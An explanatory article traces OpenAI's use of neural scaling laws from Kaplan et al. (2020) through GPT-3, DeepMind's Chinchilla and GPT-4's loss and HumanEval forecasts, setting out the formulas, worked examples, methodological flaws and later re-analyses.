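# OpenAI's case for extrapolating scaling laws, from Kaplan et al. (2020) to GPT-4 and after

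## Controlled experiments on small language models: Kaplan et al., 2020

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's performance to its size, the amount of data it learned from, or the amount of computing used to train it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has argued since 2020 that such formulas are reliable enough to forecast a large model's performance from the results of much smaller ones.

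Developers want forecasts because they can train a small model fifty times with different settings and keep the best version, but they can't afford to do that with their largest model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this as the main motive, stating that for very large runs "it is not feasible to do extensive model-specific tuning". The company therefore designed its training methods to behave predictably across scales, and it predicted some of GPT-4's results from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. The idea is still current at OpenAI, whose chief scientist proposed prediction error in November 2026 as a common measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

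Scaling forecasts can cover different things, such as how well a model will guess the next word or how best to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data. It is possible to get the first roughly right and the second wrong, which is more or less what happened in 2020. Whether a model will be able to write a working program and whether it will be more intelligent in some general sense are further questions.

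### Loss, compute and power laws

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the standard score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the score for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The average of these scores over every token in a test text is the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss, measured in nats. A token assigned a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token assigned one chance in a hundred adds 4.6, so a lower loss is better. Log-perplexity, the label on OpenAI's 2026 chart, is another name for the loss. Raschka notes that it measures prediction, not success at tasks.

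A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its size is the number of parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. This is about six operations per parameter per token, with two to make the prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. Large totals are given in petaflop/s-days (PF-days). One PF-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the number a machine performs in a day at a million billion operations per second.

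In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Extrapolation means using a formula outside the range of the data it was fitted to, which for a power law means extending that line past the last data point. This is very easy to do, but it can mislead because many curves look straight over a short enough range.

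### The design of the study

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how loss changes as models, datasets and compute grow. They worked mainly with the Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embedding parameters, the tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers. They left these out because the trend with size was cleaner without them, but this choice later caused problems.

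The team trained its models on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages linked in Reddit posts that had earned at least three karma. It contains about 23 billion tokens, of which the team held back 660 million for testing. Most models trained for 250,000 parameter updates, processing a batch of 524,288 tokens before each one. The team recorded the loss throughout training, so each run also showed the loss after shorter training.

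Kaplan et al. varied one factor at a time and held the others fixed. To isolate the effect of model size, they trained models of many sizes on the whole dataset nearly to convergence, the point where further training stops helping. To isolate the effect of data, they trained a model of about 700 million parameters on subsets as small as 22 million tokens, stopping when the test loss stopped falling. They also varied the shape of the network at a fixed number of parameters and found that it had little effect. A wide, shallow network of 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrow one with 48.

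This matters for forecasting because if every change of depth or width moved the loss a good deal, each design would need its own curve. Kaplan and colleagues also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and general web text outside their training data. The loss there was somewhat higher, but it fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2.

### The three laws

When neither of the other two quantities held the model back, loss followed a power law in each of size, data and compute.

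| What limits the model | Fitted law for the loss | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | L(N) = (88 trillion / N)^0.076 | loss × 0.95 |
| Tokens of data, D | L(D) = (54 trillion / D)^0.095 | loss × 0.94 |
| Compute, Cmin, in PF-days | L(Cmin) = (310 million / Cmin)^0.050 | loss × 0.97 |

The large constants depend on how one splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The forecast depends on the exponents. Kaplan and colleagues report that the relations held over six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute, but only a little over two in data, so the data law was tested over the narrowest range. A further formula, which combines model size and data, implies that a model eight times larger needs only about five times the data to avoid overfitting, which is when a model learns the peculiarities of its training text at the expense of its performance on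 new text.

The compute law uses Cmin rather than the compute that the runs actually consumed, because the runs used a fixed batch size that wasted some of it. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that each training run has a critical batch size, beyond which adding tokens to a batch brings little benefit. This size grows as the loss falls. The paper's formula gives about 40,000 tokens at a loss of 6 and about a million at a loss of 3. With the batch fixed at 524,288 tokens, a run that only got down to a loss of 6 had wasted more than 90% of its compute, while a run that reached 3 had wasted about a third.

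So the weakest runs used much more compute than they needed, and the strongest only somewhat more. On a graph of loss against compute, this pushes the left end of the line to the right and makes the slope too steep. Cmin is an estimate of the compute each run would have needed with a batch far below the critical size. The correction changes the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050, and Kaplan and colleagues say that only the corrected trend should be used for prediction. Over a millionfold increase in compute, the raw trend predicts that loss will drop to 46% of its starting value, and the corrected one predicts 50%. At these exponents, that gap corresponds to a several-fold difference in compute.

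### A worked example

With the corrected exponent of 0.050, multiplying compute by 1,000 multiplies the loss by 1,000^−0.050, or about 0.71. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 at 1 PF-day and 1.88 at 1,000 PF-days. This would raise the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token (the geometric mean) from 7% to 15%.

Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The case for scaling is that these steeply diminishing returns are steady and known in advance.

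The small exponent also makes forecasts of the loss from a given compute budget much less sensitive to errors in its value than forecasts of the budget needed to reach a given loss. When Kaplan and colleagues derived the compute exponent from their formula for training curves, instead of fitting it directly, they got 0.054. With that value, a thousandfold increase in compute gives a loss of 1.83 instead of 1.88, a difference of under 3%. But the compute needed to halve the loss drops from about 1,050,000 times the original amount to about 375,000 times.

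### The recommended recipe

Kaplan and colleagues also estimated how best to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training data. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model would be about 155 times as large but trained on only 6.5 times as much text. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

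The recipe favours larger models even though loss falls faster with data (an exponent of 0.095) than with parameters (0.076), an apparent contradiction that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The two are consistent because the data exponent describes a model that has used up a limited dataset, whereas the recipe assumes plenty of fresh text and limited compute. Under those conditions, the loss in Kaplan et al.'s formula has two parts. One depends on model size and shrinks slowly as the model grows, with an exponent of about 0.077. The other is the penalty for stopping training early, which shrinks with further training and has an exponent of 0.76, about ten times as large. A modest amount of extra training is therefore enough to control the second part, and most of the additional compute should go towards a larger model.

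Training should therefore stop well short of convergence, at a loss about 10% above what the model would eventually reach. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that, compared with the usual practice of training to within 2% of the converged loss, this would reach the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger but 65% less compute. This approach influenced the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model of 2020, but in 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate.

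### Where the paper expected its laws to fail

A pure power law approaches zero, but loss on real text cannot, because language is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model would have some loss, which later work calls the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data but stated that the loss must eventually flatten.

Kaplan et al. also found that two of their laws eventually contradict each other. If a developer follows their recipe as compute grows, the amount of training text grows only slowly, roughly as compute to the power 0.26. The data law sets a lower limit on the loss for a given amount of text, and that limit falls roughly as compute to the power −0.03. The compute law has the loss falling faster, as compute to the power −0.050, so it eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. At least one of the two laws must break down by that point.

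The paper estimates that the two lines cross at about 10,000 PF-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. It gives these figures an uncertainty of about an order of magnitude in either direction. The lines are nearly parallel, so a tiny change in either slope moves the crossing a long way. Putting the paper's rounded constants into the formulas gives a crossing nearer 100,000 PF-days.

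Kaplan and colleagues described the crossing point as "many orders of magnitude away", which seems overstated. By their own accounting, their largest model would have needed about 14 PF-days for the full training schedule, which puts their central estimate of the crossing point about three orders of magnitude away in compute and slightly less in model size. They also conjectured, but did not test, that the crossing might mark the point where a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in the text, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the unpredictability of language itself.

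An appendix lists further caveats. The most basic is that the laws were regularities in data that no theory explained, and without an explanation, the authors wrote, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". They had little confidence in their predictions of the critical batch size far outside the range they had measured, which matters because Cmin depends on it. The joint formula for size and data fitted poorly on the smallest datasets. The compute estimate left out computation that grows with the length of text a model processes at once. They had not tried higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each update) for short runs. They also acknowledged that they might have failed to tune a setting with an important effect on scaling.

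### What small runs can and cannot show

The evidence is strong within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the loss by only about 0.02, while the trends covered several nats. Power laws fitted clearly better than the alternatives they tried, such as logarithms. The paper also includes a small test of extrapolation. The team left the one-layer models out of the size fit, along with the largest models that had not finished converging, and reported that the line still extended well in both directions. This is encouraging, but the extrapolation covered a much smaller range than a factor of 1,000.

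A good fit is weaker evidence beyond the fitted range than it looks, and the recommended recipe for model size is the best illustration. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first copied the 2020 set-up closely and found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.84 or 0.86, depending on the dataset, close to the 2020 figure of 0.88 before the batch-size correction. When they fixed three flaws, the exponent fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. The straight line fitted almost perfectly both times, with an R² (the share of variation that the line accounts for) of at least 0.997, so no one could have told from the quality of the fit which exponent was wrong.

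All three flaws affected small models more than large ones. The 2020 count of operations left out the network's final layer, which accounts for little of the total in a big model but up to about 90% in a tiny one. The warmup, during which the learning rate climbs from zero, lasted 3,000 updates for every model, longer than some of the smallest should have trained in total. And the team had not tuned the batch size and related settings separately for each model size. Any error that shrinks as models grow changes the slope of the fitted line, and therefore the forecast. Kaplan and colleagues had found and corrected one such error, the batch-size problem, but not these three.

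Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, made a related point without large experiments. They used DeepMind's later formula, which includes a constant for irreducible loss and has model size growing as compute to the power of about 0.5, to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in the 2020 size range. They counted parameters in the 2020 way. A power law fitted to this data gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73. The true relation was a gentle curve on logarithmic axes, but a straight line fitted it closely over that range. A fit of loss against compute, with no constant in the formula, also roughly reproduced the 2020 exponent. So the small runs could not establish whether loss would approach zero or level off above it.

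The recipe for model size held up less well than the loss forecast, mostly because loss is so insensitive to the recipe. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model from 0.6 to 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss, and by their compute law 20% more compute changes the loss by less than 1%. Small experiments can therefore estimate the lowest achievable loss quite precisely while leaving the model size that achieves it uncertain. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, scaling model size with an exponent of 0.73 instead of 0.50 produces a model about five times too large.

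The 2020 experiments measured loss, so they provide almost no evidence about models' abilities. Kaplan et al. left it to later research to determine whether a lower loss would improve results on language tasks. They suspected that smooth loss curves might hide abrupt changes in what models can do, and compared this to economic growth, where the steady rise of the total does not show which inventions produced it.

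## Tests in other media and at larger scale: Henighan et al., GPT-3 and Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues had studied only web text, with models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Their laws might have been specific to text, or might have stopped holding just above that size. OpenAI checked both possibilities in 2020, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeated the work on a larger scale in 2022. The loss trend largely held in these tests, but the advice on how to allocate compute did not.

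### Images, video and mathematics

Because a Transformer can model any sequence of tokens, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, applied the same method to images, video, images paired with captions, and mathematics problems. They shrank about 100 million web images to squares of 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side and listed the red, green and blue values of every pixel in order, giving 192 tokens for the smallest squares and 3,072 for the largest. For video, a separate network compressed each frame into 256 tokens, and the model predicted 16 frames in a row. A program generated the mathematics problems, which covered algebra, calculus, probability and other areas, and only the answers counted towards the loss.

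On most of these data the loss visibly levelled off, so a pure power law no longer fitted. The team added a constant:

L(x) = L∞ + (x0/x)^α

Here x is the model size, the compute or the amount of data, and x0 and α are fitted numbers. The second term is the reducible loss, which follows a power law even when the total loss does not. As x grows, the reducible loss shrinks towards zero and the total loss approaches L∞, the irreducible loss.

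To see what the two terms might mean, suppose a model has to predict tosses of a fair coin. Its best prediction gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, for a loss of 0.69 nats per toss. This is the coin's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the data themselves are. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 1.20 nats. The extra 0.51 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Cross-entropy loss always equals the entropy plus this divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

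That identity is exact, but matching its two parts to the two terms of the fitted curve assumes that an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data would learn the true probabilities. If it would, L∞ is the entropy of the data and the reducible loss is the gap between model and data. If training always left some error, L∞ would include that error too. The mathematics results show that this can happen. The question determines the answer, so the answer's entropy is zero. Yet on test problems harder than those in training, the fitted constant was 0.28 nats when the team extrapolated in model size and 0.14 in compute.

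The interpretation works best for the 8×8-pixel images. The fit to compute gives an irreducible loss of 602 nats per image and a reducible loss of about 4 nats at 1 PF-day. Models with around a billion parameters came within a few nats of the irreducible loss, so Henighan and colleagues describe them as nearly perfect models of these images. A separate fit to dataset size gives an irreducible loss of 599 nats. The two estimates agree to within 1%, but the 3-nat difference is about as large as the remaining reducible loss.

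According to the fitted curves, getting within 1 nat of the loss floor takes far more compute for larger images: 1,900 PF-days for 8×8, 17 billion for 16×16 and 2.7 × 10^26 for 32×32. Models with only about 10,000 parameters did worse than the trend on video and on the larger images, so a forecast that relied on them would have been skewed.

The loss on text showed no clear levelling off, even with GPT-3's results included, and the team could not estimate the entropy of language. But OpenAI later included an irreducible term in its forecast of GPT-4's loss.

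### What lower loss was good for

Henighan and colleagues found that larger image models kept getting better at classification even when their generative loss was close to its floor. They took models that had learned to generate 32×32 images, replaced the final layer with a classifier, and trained them further to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. The error rate kept falling as a power law in model size, even above 10 million parameters, where the generative loss had nearly stopped improving. Models that learned from the labels alone began to overfit at much smaller sizes.

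An improvement that barely changes the total loss can matter a great deal for a particular task, because the task may involve far less information than the whole image. Picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes at most 6.9 nats, whereas the irreducible loss of a 32×32 image is about 6,800 nats, most of it presumably unpredictable detail.

In the mathematics experiments, the team trained models on problems up to a certain difficulty and tested them on harder ones. Larger models did better, but only because they had a lower loss on the training problems. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems.

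The team also estimated the best model size for each compute budget, and found that it grew as compute to a power between 0.64 and 0.75 in every medium, close to the 0.73 for text. They had not expected such agreement. It supports the 2020 recipe less strongly than ten independent results would, because the experiments shared a method. Porian and colleagues point out that this method had two of the flaws they had found in the text study, the uncounted final layer and the overly long warmup. When they kept those two flaws in their own text experiments and tuned the other settings, they got 0.72. Henighan and colleagues also did not correct for wasteful batch sizes. Porian and colleagues leave open the right split between model size and data for images.

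### GPT-3 as a test of the trend

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest model in the original study. They trained it and seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 PF-days of compute.

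The GPT-3 paper's graph of loss against compute also includes six tiny models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. With the constants Henighan and colleagues report, the fitted line is L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where L is loss and C is compute in PF-days. The power law from Kaplan et al. continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with "only a slight (if any) departure".

At GPT-3's compute, this line gives a loss of 1.73. The corrected law that Kaplan and colleagues had published four months earlier gives 1.76, less than 2% higher, which is impressive for an extrapolation of more than a hundredfold. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3 learned from a different mix of text and processed passages twice as long. Henighan and colleagues estimated that these differences could shift the loss by up to about 2%, as much as the discrepancy itself. OpenAI also published the new line together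 with the results, so it was not a forecast.

Training GPT-3 took roughly a third of the 10,000 PF-days at which the 2020 laws were expected to contradict each other. That estimate was rough enough that the laws could have broken down at GPT-3's scale. They didn't, which is mild evidence against an early failure, but they could still fail at ten times GPT-3's compute.

The loss curve was much smoother than the results on individual tasks. Brown and colleagues tested the models "few-shot", meaning that the prompt contained solved examples and the model answered a new one without further training. One test consisted of 2,000 random addition problems with numbers of up to three digits, and only an exactly correct answer counted. Every model up to 6.7 billion parameters got fewer than 1% right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8.4%, and GPT-3 got 80%. Between those two models, compute grew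 14-fold, but the loss given by the fitted line fell by only 12%.

Memorisation does not explain the jump, since the team searched the training text for the problems and found only 0.8% of them. The scoring may explain part of it. If a model got each of three digits right independently, scores of 8.4% and 80% would correspond to 44% and 93% per digit, a big but less sudden improvement.

Performance on other tasks changed with model size in different ways. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, rose smoothly as models grew. On a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, all the smaller models stayed near chance and only GPT-3 began to do better. All the models failed at spelling words backwards, with GPT-3 getting fewer than 1 in 200 right. No one could have told from the loss curve alone which task would follow which pattern.

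### Chinchilla and the corrected recipe

Brown and colleagues had used the 2020 analysis to train "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". Other laboratories did the same, and by 2022 models with up to 530 billion parameters had been trained on only about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked whether this was the best use of compute. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training tokens.

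For the training-curve estimate, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths and noted which one had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. For the fixed-budget estimate, they chose nine compute budgets and spent each of them on models of many sizes. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large sees too little text, so a graph of loss against size has a valley with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the runs:

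L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. Since compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can shrink one of these two terms only by increasing the other. The model size that minimises the total loss grows as compute to the power β/(α+β), which is one half when α and β are equal.

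| Estimate | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Under the 2020 recipe, ten times the compute should be spent on a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text. If model size and text grow with equal exponents, each increases by a factor of about 3.2.

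The 0.46 is slightly lower than Chinchilla's other two estimates, and its published confidence interval, from 0.454 to 0.455, is implausibly narrow. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues, reconstructed part of the data and challenged those intervals. Its refitted constants, which Pearce and Song quote, give 0.51.

DeepMind had a 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, trained on 300 billion tokens. The new estimates implied that the same compute would be better used to train a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and called it Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also had a lower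 loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts, but it was more likely to have seen some of them before because it had four times as much training data.

This was a successful extrapolation, because the largest of the nine budgets was about 190 times smaller than Gopher's. But the evidence is a comparison of two large runs, and some of Chinchilla's gain came from a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The best model size also seemed to grow slightly more slowly at high compute, so even the new recipe may make very large models too big.

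### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, which improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it over about 130 billion tokens in every run, and used loss measurements from much earlier in the run to estimate the results of shorter training. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the measurements made short training look worse than it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gave a similar explanation in October 2026, blaming early, unconverged training for the bias towards large models.

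The schedule matters much less than this suggests. Porian and colleagues corrected the 2020 set-up one step at a time. Counting the final layer lowered the exponent from about 0.85 to 0.70, and shortening the warmup lowered it to 0.60. Matching the schedule to the length of each run lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the other settings closed the rest of the gap, even though the learning rate in that experiment did not fall after warmup.

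The effect of the warmup is the least obvious of these. Small models needed extra text to get through it, which inflated the optimal amount of data at the low end of the compute range. The optimal amount of data therefore seemed to grow slowly as compute increased, so model size seemed to need to grow quickly.

Pearce and Song attributed more of the gap to how the 2020 team had counted parameters. They trained five very small models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Porian and colleagues ran much larger experiments, in which the counting error explains less than half of the gap. The two papers disagree about how much each cause contributed, but both get an exponent near 0.5 and find that the schedule has little effect on it.

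### How the trend held with the wrong recipe

The Chinchilla results led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. GPT-3 was more than three times that size and was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Yet the mistake hardly affected the loss. Putting GPT-3's size and data into DeepMind's formula, with either the original or the refitted constants, gives a loss only 1% to 2% above the best achievable with that compute, a gap that is hard to see on a logarithmic graph. The same formula implies that a better split could have reached GPT-3's loss with about 40% to 60% of the compute. A trend can therefore hold even when the developer uses around twice the necessary compute for each point on it. A straight line is evidence that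 one way of training improves steadily with scale, but a better way may reach a lower loss with the same compute.

Luck may also have helped the 2020 trend. Porian and colleagues found that its errors nearly cancelled out, because poor settings made the loss of small models too high while the uncounted final layer made their compute look too low. Their curve of loss against compute with all the flaws almost coincides with the curve without them. However, a power law with a constant extrapolated well in the fully tuned experiment but badly in the others, so they suggested that a predictable loss trend is a sign of well-chosen settings.

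The new recipe also removes most of the contradiction between the 2020 laws. If training text grows as the square root of compute, the lowest loss the data law allows falls as compute to the power −0.048. That is almost as fast as the compute law's −0.050, so the two lines cross only at a much larger amount of compute.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising loss with a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that developers now train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run.

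Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines DeepMind's exponents with the 2020 paper's way of joining the effects of model size and data. On one large set of training runs, DeepMind's formula and the new one fit almost equally well, with R² values of 0.995 and 0.998 respectively, but the new one cuts the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds. For the most distant extrapolations in the same test, the new formula is barely better than DeepMind's, and a modified version of DeepMind's beats it.

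## Forecasts made before the result: GPT-4's loss and HumanEval scores

For GPT-3, OpenAI published the trend line and the results together. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, it says it made its forecasts before training finished. That is a harder test, because the forecaster can't adjust the curve to fit a result that isn't known yet. OpenAI describes two forecasts, which later accounts often treat as one.

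| | Loss | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Loss on OpenAI's internal code | Mean log pass rate on groups of Python problems |
| Formula | L(C) = aC^b + c | −mean log(pass rate) = αC^(−k) |
| Compute of the models in the fit | At most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's | At most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's |
| Timing | Shortly after training began, without partial results | Before training ended, using only information from before it began |

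### The loss forecast

In the loss formula, C is training compute, a and b are fitted numbers (b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows) and c is the irreducible loss. OpenAI fitted the formula to small models trained in the same way as GPT-4. It measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data, because the code was a large and convenient test set. In the published chart, GPT-4's loss lies on the line extended from the smaller models.

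Extrapolating by a factor of 10,000 with three fitted numbers is risky. A curve with a high floor and a steep slope can fit the small runs almost as well as one with a low floor and a gentle slope, but the two separate at larger scales. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of law to several independent samples of runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. The team also found no usable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. This finding is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that its forecast worked because its training methods behave predictably across scales.

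Loss forecasts were also accurate in an independent test with published numbers. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They forecast the loss of two of the largest runs from experiments that used about 300 times less compute, and both forecasts were within 0.7%. But when they trained models on filtered English web pages and measured the loss on code, the forecasts were often far off. The accuracy of a loss forecast therefore depends partly on how the test text relates to the training text, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed what GPT-4's training data contained.

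### From loss to pass rates

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python programming problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The model writes a function and a program runs tests on it. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass. OpenAI takes the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averages these logarithms over a group of problems P, and reverses the sign:

−E_P[log(pass rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

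E_P is the average over the group, and α and k are positive fitted numbers. The left side is zero when every attempt passes, so under the formula pass rates approach 100% as compute grows.

OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose this form, but *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar one from the loss. A model writes a program one token at a time, so its chance of producing a particular correct program is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is the total loss over the program's tokens. If the loss on every token falls as a power law with the same exponent and no floor, the total does too. The derivation also assumes that one correct program is much more likely than all the others. These are strong assumptions, and OpenAI calls the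 relation approximate and notes that results on a single problem sometimes get worse with scale.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the typical pass rate (the geometric mean over the group) is 5% for a model with 1/10,000 of the final compute and 15% for one with 1/1,000. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 3.00 and 1.90, so ten times the compute multiplies this quantity by 0.633. Three more tenfold steps at the same ratio give 1.20, 0.76 and 0.48, which correspond to pass rates of 30%, 47% and, for the full-size model, 62%. Extending the raw pass rates instead would give 45% if each step added ten points, and an impossible 405% if each step tripled the rate. The forecast is sensitive to small measurement errors. Measuring 14% or 16% instead of 15% would change it to 57% or 66%.

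The geometric mean differs from the HumanEval score that developers usually publish, which is an ordinary average. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its ordinary average is about 46% but its geometric mean is 9.5%. OpenAI reports an ordinary average of 67% for GPT-4 but does not include a prediction of that number in its account of the forecasts.

Averaging logarithms also fails when a model never solves a problem, because its estimated pass rate is then zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A single such problem makes the average useless. Making more attempts helps, but it can take a lot of compute. If the true pass rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred attempts have only a 1% chance of including a success, and it takes about 30,000 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved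 at least once in a large number of attempts.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and used the smaller models' results to sort the other 149 into six groups by difficulty. It plotted only the third-easiest group, for which it calls the forecast "very accurate". It says the forecasts for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. OpenAI doesn't explain the exception. The reason may be that the formula lets the failure rate fall toward zero, so it predicts nearly perfect results on easy problems, and any lasting source of failure, such as an ambiguous problem, keeps the model below the forecast.

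The missing hard problems matter more, because OpenAI wants capability forecasts to improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. For those decisions, a developer most needs to know about tasks that small models cannot do at all, and the method has nothing to extrapolate from for such tasks.

OpenAI also withheld the fitted constants, the amount of compute it used and the size of the errors. Its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders can see that GPT-4's results lie close to the predicted curves in both charts, but they cannot refit the curves or check the five groups of HumanEval problems that OpenAI didn't plot. OpenAI doesn't say where it registered the HumanEval forecasts either. The evidence is still better than a curve drawn after the result, but readers have to trust OpenAI about the timing and most of the results.

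OpenAI acknowledges that some abilities "remain hard to predict". Its example is Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The task asks whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, in cases where the outcome suggests the opposite. Accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew, so a curve fitted to them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

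### Pass-rate forecasts outside OpenAI

Hu and colleagues published an attempt to forecast pass rates. To measure very low rates, they let each model attempt a problem until it had passed once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. Using models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, they forecast that a 2.4-billion-parameter model would pass HumanEval problems 5.987% of the time. The actual rate was 5.990%. They got this close by fitting a separate curve to each problem and, for problems that the small models almost never solved, using the loss on a correct solution.

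That result flatters the method somewhat. In a second series of models, the same approach was off by 3% of the true value on HumanEval and by 19% on a puzzle about guessing films from emoji. Fitting one curve to the whole test, which is closer to what OpenAI did, missed the two HumanEval results by 9% and 21%. The extrapolation was also short. Hu and colleagues trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the target used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. (They credit OpenAI with forecasting task performance from 1/10,000 of the compute, which is the figure for the loss.)

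In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Apple researchers Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a power law to minus the logarithm of average accuracy. Because they took the logarithm of the average rather than the average of the logarithms, their formula forecasts the score that developers publish. On twelve benchmarks, their forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times more compute were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The error was 1.7 points on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, so their method, like OpenAI's, cannot extrapolate from models that nearly always fail.

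In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far such forecasts can reach, using Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted a version of OpenAI's law, with an added constant, to subsets of the family trained with less and less compute, and forecast the results of the model trained with the most compute on 128 GSM8K problems. The forecasts were reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. When the fit used only models below that range, the error grew and the fitted numbers became unstable.

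OpenAI's forecast reached ten times further than that. This may be because OpenAI trained its small models for forecasting and chose problems that each of them could solve at least some of the time, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had to use partly trained versions of existing models. OpenAI's forecast may also have been less exact than it looks on a chart. The sizes of its errors, which are unpublished, would help settle this.

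Schaeffer and colleagues' results are also a reason to be wary of fitted ceilings. With one attempt per problem, their fitted constant was about 2, which would limit the pass rate to about 14% no matter how much compute a developer used. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, although it had solved examples in its prompt and had been trained on some of the benchmark's training problems. The 14% is at most a limit for one family of models.

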